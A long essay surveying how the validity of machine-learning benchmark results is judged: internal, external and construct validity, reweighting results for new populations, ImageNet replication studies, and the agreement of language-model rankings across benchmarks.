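AI researchers face the same choice between senses of internal validity, and Elangovan and colleagues use a strong one. Nothing in the thousand emails of their example shows that the signature "FROM-ORG-A" is irrelevant to sentiment. The researchers know this because they know how customers elsewhere express anger. They are using knowledge of other populations to judge internal validity, as Persson and Wallin describe. A developer needs no such knowledge to search for test images that also appear in the training set. The priority rule is therefore most secure for this weaker kind of internal validity, which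 reveals the least about what a model has learned.

### What disappeared with construct validity

Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021), in *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, argue that part of the confusion arose because many experimenters and philosophers kept only two of Cook and Campbell's four types of validity, internal and external. With only these two types, it is easy to assume that an experiment has a single conclusion, which either holds elsewhere or doesn't. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo call this assumption "one experiment, one inference".

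Their main example is a World Bank program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave mothers food and taught them about nutrition, and their children's health improved. A program in Bangladesh that followed the same model failed, and writers on evidence often cite the pair as a problem of external validity. But in Bangladeshi households the father or the mother-in-law often manages the food. Someone who knew this might have described the Indian result as the effect of supporting whoever manages a household's food. Under that description, the Bangladeshi program often supported the wrong person, so its failure doesn't count against the finding. The mistake was in the description of the treatment, which is a matter of construct validity.

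The new description makes a prediction. If a program in Bangladesh supported the fathers and mothers-in-law and the children still didn't benefit, that would count against it too. This matters because a new description is easy to find once a program has failed, and a clever enough one could excuse almost any failure.

Jiménez-Buedo and Russo accept that the distinction between internal and external validity does little harm where everyone agrees on what the treatment and outcome stand for. They contrast this with a study in which people leaving a laboratory passed a charity's donation box. People gave more if the experimenter had also told them they could donate. This finding could be about charities or about the games economists use to study generosity, and the experiment doesn't determine which.

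They also point out that Campbell's group moved threats from one type of validity to another over the years. For instance, the group moved reliance on a single way of measuring something from external to construct validity. The lists of threats were mainly meant to help researchers notice problems, so it isn't surprising that AI researchers who borrow the categories classify the same problem differently.

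Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, turn the point about constructs into a direct argument against the priority rule. They write a general causal claim as

$$\text{“}\alpha \text{ causes } \beta \text{ in } \gamma\text{”}$$

where $\alpha$ is the cause, $\beta$ the effect and $\gamma$ the conditions. In their fictional example, a laboratory randomly sends people summoned for jury service either a plain reminder or a postcard that threatens fines. The threat raises turnout by 10% in one California county and has no effect in the next. The claim "enforcement messages cause juror turnout" can be wrong in four ways:

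- The cause has the wrong name. Perhaps the threatening postcard worked because its text was longer.
- The relation isn't causal. Perhaps people who already planned to come happened to receive more of the threats.
- The effect has the wrong name. Perhaps the clerk recorded excused absences as attendance.
- The conditions are wrong. Perhaps threats work only in some communities.

Esterling and colleagues conclude that no type of validity has priority, because the claim needs all four parts. Without construct validity, the laboratory could say only that something it did affected something it measured.

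Their argument still allows a practical version of the rule. Although a claim needs all its parts, researchers have to check them in some order, and it makes sense to start with faults that are easy to find and would spoil many conclusions. For an AI benchmark, searching the training data for test answers is often such a check. But this approach won't always put internal validity first. If a hospital's records don't reliably show who had pneumonia, it may be better to find that out before spending weeks perfecting the data split.

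### Reweighting a result for a new population

Reiss argues, in part, that nobody has a dependable method for extending results. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, offer one for some situations. They study "transportability", the license to transfer a causal effect from an experiment to a population that researchers can only observe. They use diagrams to record how the two populations differ, then apply formal rules to determine whether the effect in the target population can be worked out, and from which data.

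In the simplest case, the populations differ only in their mix of groups $z$, such as age groups. The formula is then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

$P$ refers to the experiment and $P^*$ to the target, while $do(x)$ means that someone sets the treatment to $x$ instead of observing it. The formula averages the experiment's group results, weighting each group by its share of the target.

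Suppose that in the trial of the coding assistant, half the programmers were novices, who finished 30% sooner with it, and half were experienced, who finished 10% sooner. Both groups take equally long without it, so the average saving is 20%. At another company, 90% of programmers are experienced. The expected saving there is

$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 12\%$$

This works only if the assistant helps a novice at the new company as much as it helped a novice in the trial, and likewise for experienced programmers. The trial must also have included every group that the new company employs.

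Choosing the groups requires causal knowledge. Suppose every novice in the trial used editor A and every experienced programmer used editor B, but only experience affects how much the assistant helps. Researchers couldn't tell from the trial data whether to group people by editor or by experience, because both produce the same groups. If everyone at the new company uses editor A, grouping by editor predicts a saving of 30%, when the true figure is 12%.

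External validity depends on causal assumptions, just as internal validity does. *Variable selection when estimating effects in external target populations* describes the two sets of assumptions as parallel and notes that the same statistical methods can be used for both kinds of validity. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* adds that the assumptions become more plausible, and complex adjustment less necessary, as the study and target populations become more alike.

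Developers can reweight a model's scores in the same way. Suppose a model finds 90% of collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 60% of those without one. If 80% of cases in the test set have drains, it finds 84% overall. In an emergency department where 10% of cases have drains, it should find 63%. But reweighting by region would have failed badly for the satellite images, because the classifier's accuracy within Africa fell sharply between the two periods.

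### One error about one population

Epidemiologists have a term that removes the need to rank the two kinds of validity. A study has target validity, as *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* explains, when it has internal validity and also external validity for a given target. The term comes from Westreich and colleagues (2019). If $\hat{\theta}$ is a study's estimate of an effect, the total error about the target splits into two parts:

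$$\hat{\theta} - \theta_{\text{target}} = (\hat{\theta} - \theta_{\text{study}}) + (\theta_{\text{study}} - \theta_{\text{target}})$$

The first bracket is the error about the people studied, and the second is the difference between them and the target.

At the company with mostly experienced programmers, the true saving is 12%. A flawless trial on the original mix gives 20%, which is 8 points too high for this company. Suppose the company instead compares its own programmers who chose to use the assistant with those who didn't, and gets 15%, which is 3 points too high because keener people chose it. That study has worse internal validity than the trial, but its estimate is closer to the company's true saving.

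The two errors can also offset each other. If some of the control group in the trial had secretly used a chatbot, the estimate might have dropped from 20% to 14%, which happens to be closer to the true figure at the new company. Fixing the trial would then make its estimate less accurate for that company.

This is a good argument against ranking studies by internal validity alone, but randomization still matters. In practice the company wouldn't know whether self-selection had added 3 points or 30. Random assignment removes that source of error, leaving a difference between populations that the company may be able to measure.

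The same split applies to a test score:

$$\hat{R}(f) - R_Q(f) = \big(\hat{R}(f) - R_P(f)\big) + \big(R_P(f) - R_Q(f)\big)$$

Leaked answers and small test sets affect the first bracket, and distribution shift affects the second. A buyer who cares only about $Q$ needs the total to be small.

### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, build a full account of AI benchmarks on the idea that validity belongs to claims. They compare a benchmark to a psychological test. An IQ test yields a number, and it takes further argument to conclude anything about intelligence. They write this as

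$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

A researcher who draws an inference from the measured performance of a set of models should state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against those assumptions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

They describe five kinds of validity, each with its own conditions.

| Validity | Main conditions | What a score then supports |
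|---|---|---|
| Internal | The test data are independent of the model, come independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough | The model's expected error on this benchmark |
| External | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores are informative about other metrics | Its error on other relevant benchmarks |
| Content | The problem, the data and the metric all represent the task | Its error on the task itself |
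| Consequential | The metric reflects what users gain and lose, and the task fits the application | Its usefulness in that application |
| Auxiliary | The models tested are diverse enough, and the data include every relevant input | The best performance that any model could reach |

Weather forecasting shows why consequential validity is needed. GraphCast, a neural network, outperformed the leading physical forecasting system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. But its longer-range forecasts tend to be blurry, and it doesn't produce the uncertainty estimates that energy planners rely on. Someone can accept that its average error is lower and still deny that a power company should switch to it.

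The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 illustrates auxiliary validity. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for American 15-year-olds, using years of survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These low scores don't prove that such outcomes are unpredictable, because later interviews with 40 of the children and their families pointed to other explanations, including influences that the survey had missed. For example, one child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside the immediate family.

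The same challenge counts against a fixed order of validity. The test set was small, and when researchers resampled it, the top model for school grades changed more than half the time. This internal fault undermines the claim that the winning model was best, but it hardly affects the claim that all 160 models predicted poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that their types of validity form no strict hierarchy. In their table, though, the inferences about a particular model build on one another, so a faulty estimate of its error would carry through to any exact figure for its error on the task.

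Their formula also lets any score support any conclusion if $A$ includes the assumption that whatever does well on this benchmark does well everywhere. The strength of an argument therefore depends mostly on the evidence for its assumptions. A developer can also protect any study from criticism by shrinking its claim to "the model got these 500 questions right". That is legitimate as long as the developer doesn't then sell the model on the broader claim.

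Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, applies the older list of four types of validity to models that learn from labeled examples. She illustrates construct validity with a 2016 paper that claimed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. The pictures of criminals came from identification documents, and the others came from personal and professional websites, where people tend to smile. The model could tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and the error was to call this difference "criminality".

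Anglin, like Campbell, reserves internal validity for causal claims, so she classifies several common problems differently from Freiesleben and Zezulka. Their framework has no separate entry for shortcuts, so the table classifies shortcuts by the conditions they would violate.

| Problem | Freiesleben and Zezulka | Anglin |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases also appear in the training data | Internal | Statistical conclusion |
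| The model relies on a shortcut | External or content, depending on the claim | Construct |
| Accuracy drops in a new population | External | External |
| The metric hides the errors that matter to users | Consequential | Statistical conclusion |
| Someone treats a useful predictor as a cause | No entry | Internal |

Anglin's example of college dropouts shows why the claim matters. In the United States, Black, Hispanic and poorer students drop out more often, so a model may use race, income or factors correlated with them to predict who will leave. The prediction can be accurate, but in her account, the validity error occurs when someone interprets the label without acknowledging how race and income affect schooling.

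### Validation at one hospital

In medicine, this way of thinking has led some researchers to argue that validation is always local. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out that patients and measurement methods differ from place to place and change over time. They therefore expect a model's performance to vary, and argue that no number of successful tests can make it permanently "validated". They want more validation studies, with results interpreted as applying to particular places and dates.

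Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, question whether a clinical model needs to work everywhere. For example, a model might learn that doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test when they are worried about a patient. It could be accurate there and useless at a hospital where doctors order the test differently. If nobody plans to use the model elsewhere, its failure at the second hospital is not an objection to using it at the first.

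Local accuracy isn't enough either. A model like the sepsis model that used antibiotic prescriptions can be accurate in the hospital that uses it and still add little to what doctors already know.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) gives the local approach some support. It reports that in intensive care, simpler models trained only on a hospital's own data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. When a model fails at a new site, the data alone may not show why. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) warns that looking only at the distribution of inputs or outcomes can't identify the source of a measurement error. For example, a hospital might see unusual blood results because its patients are sicker or because its laboratory equipment is badly adjusted.

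Purely local validation suffers from a shortage of cases. If a hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a year and a model finds 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Results from other hospitals can narrow that range if there is reason to think the hospitals are alike in the ways that matter. So even someone committed to local validation will often need to extrapolate from other hospitals.

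### One failure, several claims

Suppose an emergency department adopts the chest X-ray classifier that did worse on collapsed lungs without drains, and the classifier misses many untreated patients. People might have made any of the following claims about it beforehand.

| Claim | Effect of the failure | Type of validity |
|---|---|---|
| On new X-rays from the original collection, its AUC will be about 0.87 | None | Internal, as Freiesleben and Zezulka use the term |
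| It scored 0.87 because it had learned to recognize collapsed lungs, whether treated or not | Counts against the claim | Internal, as Elangovan and colleagues use the term |
| It will do as well in an emergency department | Refutes the claim | External |
| A high score on this test means skill at diagnosing collapsed lungs | Counts against the claim | Construct |

Each claim also requires different evidence. To test the explanation of the score, developers could digitally remove the drains from the original images and see whether performance falls. To test whether the benchmark measures what it is named for, a radiologist could check how many of its positive cases were still awaiting diagnosis. Testing the claim about emergency departments requires only a sample of their X-rays with reliable diagnoses, and the result would stand even if nobody learned why the model missed those patients.

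## Whether scores or rankings carry over to new data

The claims in the emergency-department example all concern how well one model scores, while Liao and colleagues mostly study claims that one method is better than another. Scores can fall on new data while the ranking of methods stays the same, in which case one researcher may conclude that external validity failed and another that it held. Image classification has the best evidence on both scores and rankings, because researchers have tried several times to rebuild or replace its main benchmark.

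### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected candidate images from the photo site Flickr, as the original researchers had, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Paid online workers picked out the images that belonged to a given class, such as "throne", from grids of 48.

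The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly the image matches its label. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers also put some of the original test images in the grids so they could choose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. The final set had 10,000 images, ten for each class.

| Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images | Original rank | New rank |
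|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy dropped by about 11 to 14 points on the new data, which Recht and colleagues equate with roughly five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed. A different model took first place, but this means little because it and the previous leader both scored 72.2% on the new data.

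To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts. In the notation used earlier, with $P$ for the source of the original test images and $Q$ for the source of the new ones, the split is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = (R_P - \hat{R}_{\text{old}}) + (R_Q - R_P) + (\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_Q)$$

The first bracket is large if researchers have tuned their models to the original test images, making the old scores too high. The second is the effect of distribution shift. The third is chance variation, about one point with 10,000 images. By Liao and colleagues' definitions, a large first bracket would be a failure of internal validity, and a large second bracket would be a failure of external validity.

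A single model's results can't separate the effect of test-set reuse from the effect of differences between the old and new images, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If researchers had been fitting their methods to the test images over the years, newer models should have lost more accuracy on new images. Instead, each extra point on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that test-set reuse was an unlikely cause and attributed the drop to small differences in how people had judged the images. They couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

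Two more test sets, drawn from the same Flickr candidates, showed how much the choice of images matters. One contained images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other contained the images that workers picked most often in each class, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The labels were correct in all the new test sets, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the networks developed after AlexNet.

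### How noisy matching lowered the scores

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the step that was supposed to make the two test sets equally clear. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would pick an image. If seven out of ten pick it, the true share might be 50% or 80%, and which is more likely depends on where the image came from. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while most of the Flickr candidates had not.

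Suppose every image is either unclear, so that half of all workers would pick it, or clear, so that 80% would. Unclear images make up 90% of the Flickr candidates but 10% of the original test set. Among the images that exactly seven of ten workers picked, 84% of the Flickr candidates are unclear, compared with 6% of the originals. A researcher who matches the two sets on "seven out of ten" is therefore matching Flickr images that, on average, about 55% of all workers would pick with original images that about 78% would pick.

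More workers per image would reduce this bias, and fewer would increase it. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by repeating the matching with only five of the original workers' judgments per image, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. They then collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier study the new images had seemed slightly clearer than the originals, at 73% against 71%. (Both figures rose in the second study, probably because it screened its workers more strictly.)

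The next step was to estimate how accurate the models would have been on new images that were truly as clear as the old ones. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies cut the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, but 40 judgments are noisy, so this corrects only part of the bias. A standard statistical correction for small samples reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. That leaves about 30% of the original drop unexplained.

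The remainder could be a real shift, overuse of the old test set or more bias of the same sort. For example, two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original images, while only the later group had approved the new ones. If the groups had slightly different standards, the originals would be clearer in a way the correction doesn't account for.

Recht and colleagues were right that the models did worse on the new images and that those images were harder. But they wrongly assumed that the two sets were equally clear, which made most of the drop look like a failure to cope with a faithful copy of the test. In Campbell's sense, this was a flaw in the comparison's internal validity, because something other than the supposed cause produced most of the difference. The mechanism, regression to the mean, is on Campbell and Stanley's list of threats to internal validity. The finding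 about how the models ranked still holds, since unclear images made the test harder for all of them.

How the original researchers selected images may also have mattered. Shirali and Hardt's *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* describes a recreation of ImageNet that selected images from the web using only their captions. Models trained on ImageNet do much worse on this version. Shirali and Hardt argue that people who choose images by looking at them favor stereotypical examples of a class, and that choosing by caption avoids much of this bias.

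### Scores on a line

*Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of shift. For each pair of old and new data, the researchers plotted every model's two accuracies against each other and used $R^2$ to measure how closely the points followed a straight line. An $R^2$ of 1 means the old score predicts the new one exactly.

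| Training data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images up to 2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Photos from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

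In tests on several of these pairs, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Where such a line exists, scores also carry over in a limited sense, because a developer who knows the line can predict a model's new score well from its old one. But finding the line requires labeled data from the new source and enough models to test on it.

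The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill $s$, and the model is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a model's accuracy is

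$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every model falls the same distance on the probit scale, but a model near 100% loses fewer percentage points.

On the probit scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and one of the weaker ones each fell by about 0.45. The best model looks much more robust in raw accuracy, where it fell from 98.4% to 95.5% while the weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. But its error rate nearly tripled, while the weaker model's did not quite double. Better models may have lost fewer percentage points because they started with higher accuracy. The argument against test-set overuse as the explanation still holds, because overuse should have made the newer models fall further on the probit scale too.

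Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on the original data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, models detect tumors in tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph the tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' images ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The original test score would therefore have given the new hospital almost no help in choosing a model.

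### A deliberately different ImageNet

The networks that Recht and colleagues tested on the rebuilt ImageNet had all learned from the same ImageNet training images. Their ranking may have held only because the training data, the classes and the source of the photographs stayed the same. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed all three in *ImageNot*, a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. They chose classes that do not appear in ImageNet and took the images from a huge web collection. Software assigned the labels by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart did so with 97% accuracy.

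Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet (2012) to designs from the early 2020s. The ranking was the same as on ImageNet. To avoid tuning the models until the expected order appeared, they decided in advance how many attempts to make at finding good settings, and used the same number for every design.

The relative gains in accuracy carried over too. Salaudeen and Hardt divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, and the ratios on the two datasets fell close to a line with a slope of 1.01. From AlexNet to the best design, accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to about 60% on ImageNot, a factor of about 1.5 on each. The match depends on measuring progress as a ratio of accuracies. The best design made about 65% fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet, but only about 33% fewer on ImageNot. Wrong labels account for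 some of that difference, because even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on mislabeled images.

This is good evidence for what Liao and colleagues call algorithm transfer, but it doesn't show that a trained model will keep its rank on new data. The choice of designs may also make the result look stronger than it is. Salaudeen and Hardt chose milestone designs that were popular enough to be in the standard software libraries, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular. They also mention earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older datasets. The chest X-rays in CheXpert are another exception, since models that did better on ImageNet did not generally do better on them.

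They use "internal validity" in yet another sense. They call the stable ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet "a form of internal validity" because the conditions were so similar, and reserve external validity for radically different conditions. Under Liao and colleagues' definitions, both cases would be external validity.

### When better models do worse

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID means in-distribution) gives the most direct counter-evidence. In several real datasets, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found groups of models in which higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on new data. Researchers who pick models by their original score, which is common practice, will then miss the ones that do best on new data. They may also not notice the reversal, because they discard the models that would reveal it before testing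 on new data.

The earlier comparison of a shortcut model with a core model shows how this can happen. The shortcut model performed better than the core model on data from the original source and after the small shift, but much worse after the large shift.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular tests of robustness contain only the milder kind of shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that identifies cows by the grass will do well on pictures from another country if the cows there also stand on grass, so those pictures don't penalize the shortcut. According to an earlier paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation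 Learning*, a test is useful only if the misleading correlation reverses in the new data or at least becomes much less informative. Such tests do not show a strong positive relation between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data.

If this is right, the straight lines partly result from researchers' choice of benchmarks. But whether a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. If most hospitals share the same shortcuts, a benchmark that leaves them intact is a poor test of shortcut learning but a fair test of how a model will do in most hospitals. A benchmark that reverses every shortcut is a better test of shortcut learning but a worse guide to performance in those hospitals. Neither kind measures how often shortcuts reverse in practice.

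A benchmark can also contain both patterns at once. Suppose half the new images have familiar backgrounds and half have unusual ones.

| | Familiar backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model on the original test | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Stronger model on the original test | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The stronger model is still ahead overall, but it is 10 points behind on the unusual backgrounds. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in widely used benchmarks. The researchers developed a method that searches new data for subsets of images on which models with higher accuracy on the original data tend to have lower accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the images.

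A search for images on which good models fail will find some by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the images in these subsets share recognizable content. A stronger check would be to select the images using one group of models and test whether the reversal also appears in another group.

### Language models disagree until they train for the test

Rankings of language models carry over less well than rankings of image classifiers. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

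$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed only slightly better, with 0.55 for the two mathematics benchmarks and an average of 0.54 among those on language understanding.

One explanation is that the models have different strengths. Another is that some developers trained their models on more practice material for a given test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and argue that it may explain why some model families appear superior. It can happen without leaked answers, because a model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice science questions will be better prepared for a science benchmark than an equally capable model that hasn't.

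Zhang and colleagues therefore prepared all 61 models the same way, training each one on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They kept 1,464 training runs in total. The average $\tau$ rose to 0.76, which means that about 88% of model pairs were in the same order, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the most unusual benchmark, a set of open-ended factual questions, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

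The agreement doesn't seem to be a by-product of the extra training. Among models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, those that predicted ordinary text better before the extra training also tended to score higher on the benchmarks after it. But agreement is easier to get with this set of models because they range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times larger than another will usually score higher on every benchmark. The same consistency may not hold among the largest current models, which are closer in ability. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks after seeing anomalies in training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed some of the cases where the method might have worked worst.

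A company that plans to train a model further on its own data should use the second ranking, which measures potential. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs the first, because a model's extra preparation for certain tasks is a real advantage on those tasks.

Two more recent papers extend the method. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the training questions with reinforcement learning at test time and reports a similar gain in agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks. It also checks on separate questions that the models aren't merely fitting the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* looks at how developers would respond. It proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. If every model gets the same tuning first, then under mild conditions there is exactly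 one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

That result doesn't settle whether users want to know about a single underlying quality. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) calculated how likely each model was to beat each other model. Within a single language and type of task, these probabilities were much closer to 0 or 1 than in random subsets of the data. An overall ranking can average out differences between languages or tasks. If a model beats its rival in 80% of comparisons in Turkish but only 20% in Portuguese, the two will look equal on a leaderboard that mixes the languages evenly, which will mislead users of both.

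### The probability that two studies agree

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, by Federico Matteucci and Gerhard Neumann (October 2026), turns the question of whether rankings hold into a probability. Imagine running a study twice, each time with $n$ test conditions drawn at random from the same pool. The study's kernel external validity is the probability that the two sets of results differ by no more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

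$$E_n(P,\varepsilon) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{MMD}(\hat{P}_X, \hat{P}_{X'}) \le \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of results, such as rankings, rather than inputs. $\hat{P}_X$ and $\hat{P}_{X'}$ are the distributions of results observed in the two studies, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between them. That distance depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two results are. One kernel compares only the position of a chosen model, another compares which models rank at the top, and another compares the whole order. A study can therefore be reliable about which model comes first without being reliable about the rest of the ranking.

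With two models and no ties, the distance between two studies' results is proportional to the difference in how often the first model wins. Suppose its true win rate is 60%, and two studies "agree" if the win rates they measure are within 10 percentage points of each other. With 10 conditions each, they agree about 51% of the time, and with 100 conditions each, about 87%. In large studies, halving the tolerance while keeping the same rate of agreement requires about four times as many conditions.

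Matteucci and Neumann applied the measure to BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks built jointly by many research groups. They excluded models and conditions with too many missing results, which left 45 models. They kept the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt fixed and treated the task's subtasks as the pool. Agreement generally rose with the number of subtasks, but in some cases it was close to 1 regardless of that number. This can happen when most models fail and therefore tie, for example on a task that asks for the checkmating move.

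The larger limitation is that both imaginary studies draw from the same pool, so the measure doesn't account for a systematic shift unless the pool already includes the kinds of conditions people will meet later. In the two-model example, suppose a company's tasks are of a different kind, and the first model wins on only 30% of them. The measure would still be 87%, because it describes agreement between samples of the original conditions. By Freiesleben and Zezulka's definitions, agreement between samples from one distribution is closer to internal validity than to external validity.

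### What would settle the matter

Recht and colleagues describe the cleanest experiment for scores but could not run it. The makers of a benchmark would collect twice as many test cases as they need, divide them at random and keep one half secret for several years. Since both halves come from the same source, any drop on the secret half beyond chance would be due to overuse of the public half. A third set, collected later by the same procedure, would then show the effect of the distribution shift. Enough people would have to judge the clarity of each image in that set independently to avoid the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found.

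To estimate how often rankings carry over, researchers would have to choose the new data sources before seeing any results. Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because accuracy dropped on them, and critics of mild benchmarks want ones where shortcuts do harm. Both are reasonable ways to study a problem, but neither gives a fair estimate of how common it is. Researchers could get one from a random sample of hospitals that are considering the same set of models. The set should include models with nearly equal original scores, because buyers have to choose between those, and some that score lower because their developers tried to remove shortcuts. If the original order held at most of these hospitals and for most groups of patients, developers could rely on it with some confidence. If results like those from Camelyon17 were common, the original ranking would be of little use to a hospital,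 even if it had predicted progress on photographs well.

To make the same comparison for language models, researchers should use tasks that users wrote after the models' training ended, and test every model both as released and after equal preparation. If the ranking after equal preparation predicted success on users' tasks better than the ranking as released, unequal practice would be the main reason that benchmarks disagree. If neither ranking predicted success well, the models would differ in ways that equal preparation doesn't remove, and a buyer would have to test them on the work they need done.

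## Whether a single failure can be traced to its cause

A buyer who tests a model on their own work may find that it does much worse than its published score. They could retrain it, collect new data, change a threshold or repair a database, but most of that effort will be wasted if the fix doesn't match the cause. Elangovan and colleagues' practical reason for separating internal from external failures was that the two need different repairs. The distinction helps only if developers can tell which failure they have, and they can't tell from one lower score alone.

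### Splitting a drop between two kinds of case

Suppose a model's cases are either easy or hard, and the developer has labeled cases both from where the model was built and from elsewhere.

| | Share at home | Accuracy at home | Share elsewhere | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 95% | 40% | 85% |
| Hard cases | 20% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| All cases | 100% | 88% | 100% | 64% |

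Overall accuracy is 24 points lower elsewhere. To see how much of this comes from having more hard cases, the developer can apply the home accuracies to the new mix:

$$0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 60\% = 74\%$$

So 14 points of the drop come from the mix of cases, and the other 10 come from lower accuracy within each kind.

The developer needs enough labeled cases to do this. With 100 cases from elsewhere (40 easy and 60 hard), the 95% margin of error on the 10-point figure is about 9 points either way, even if the home accuracies are known exactly. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3 points.

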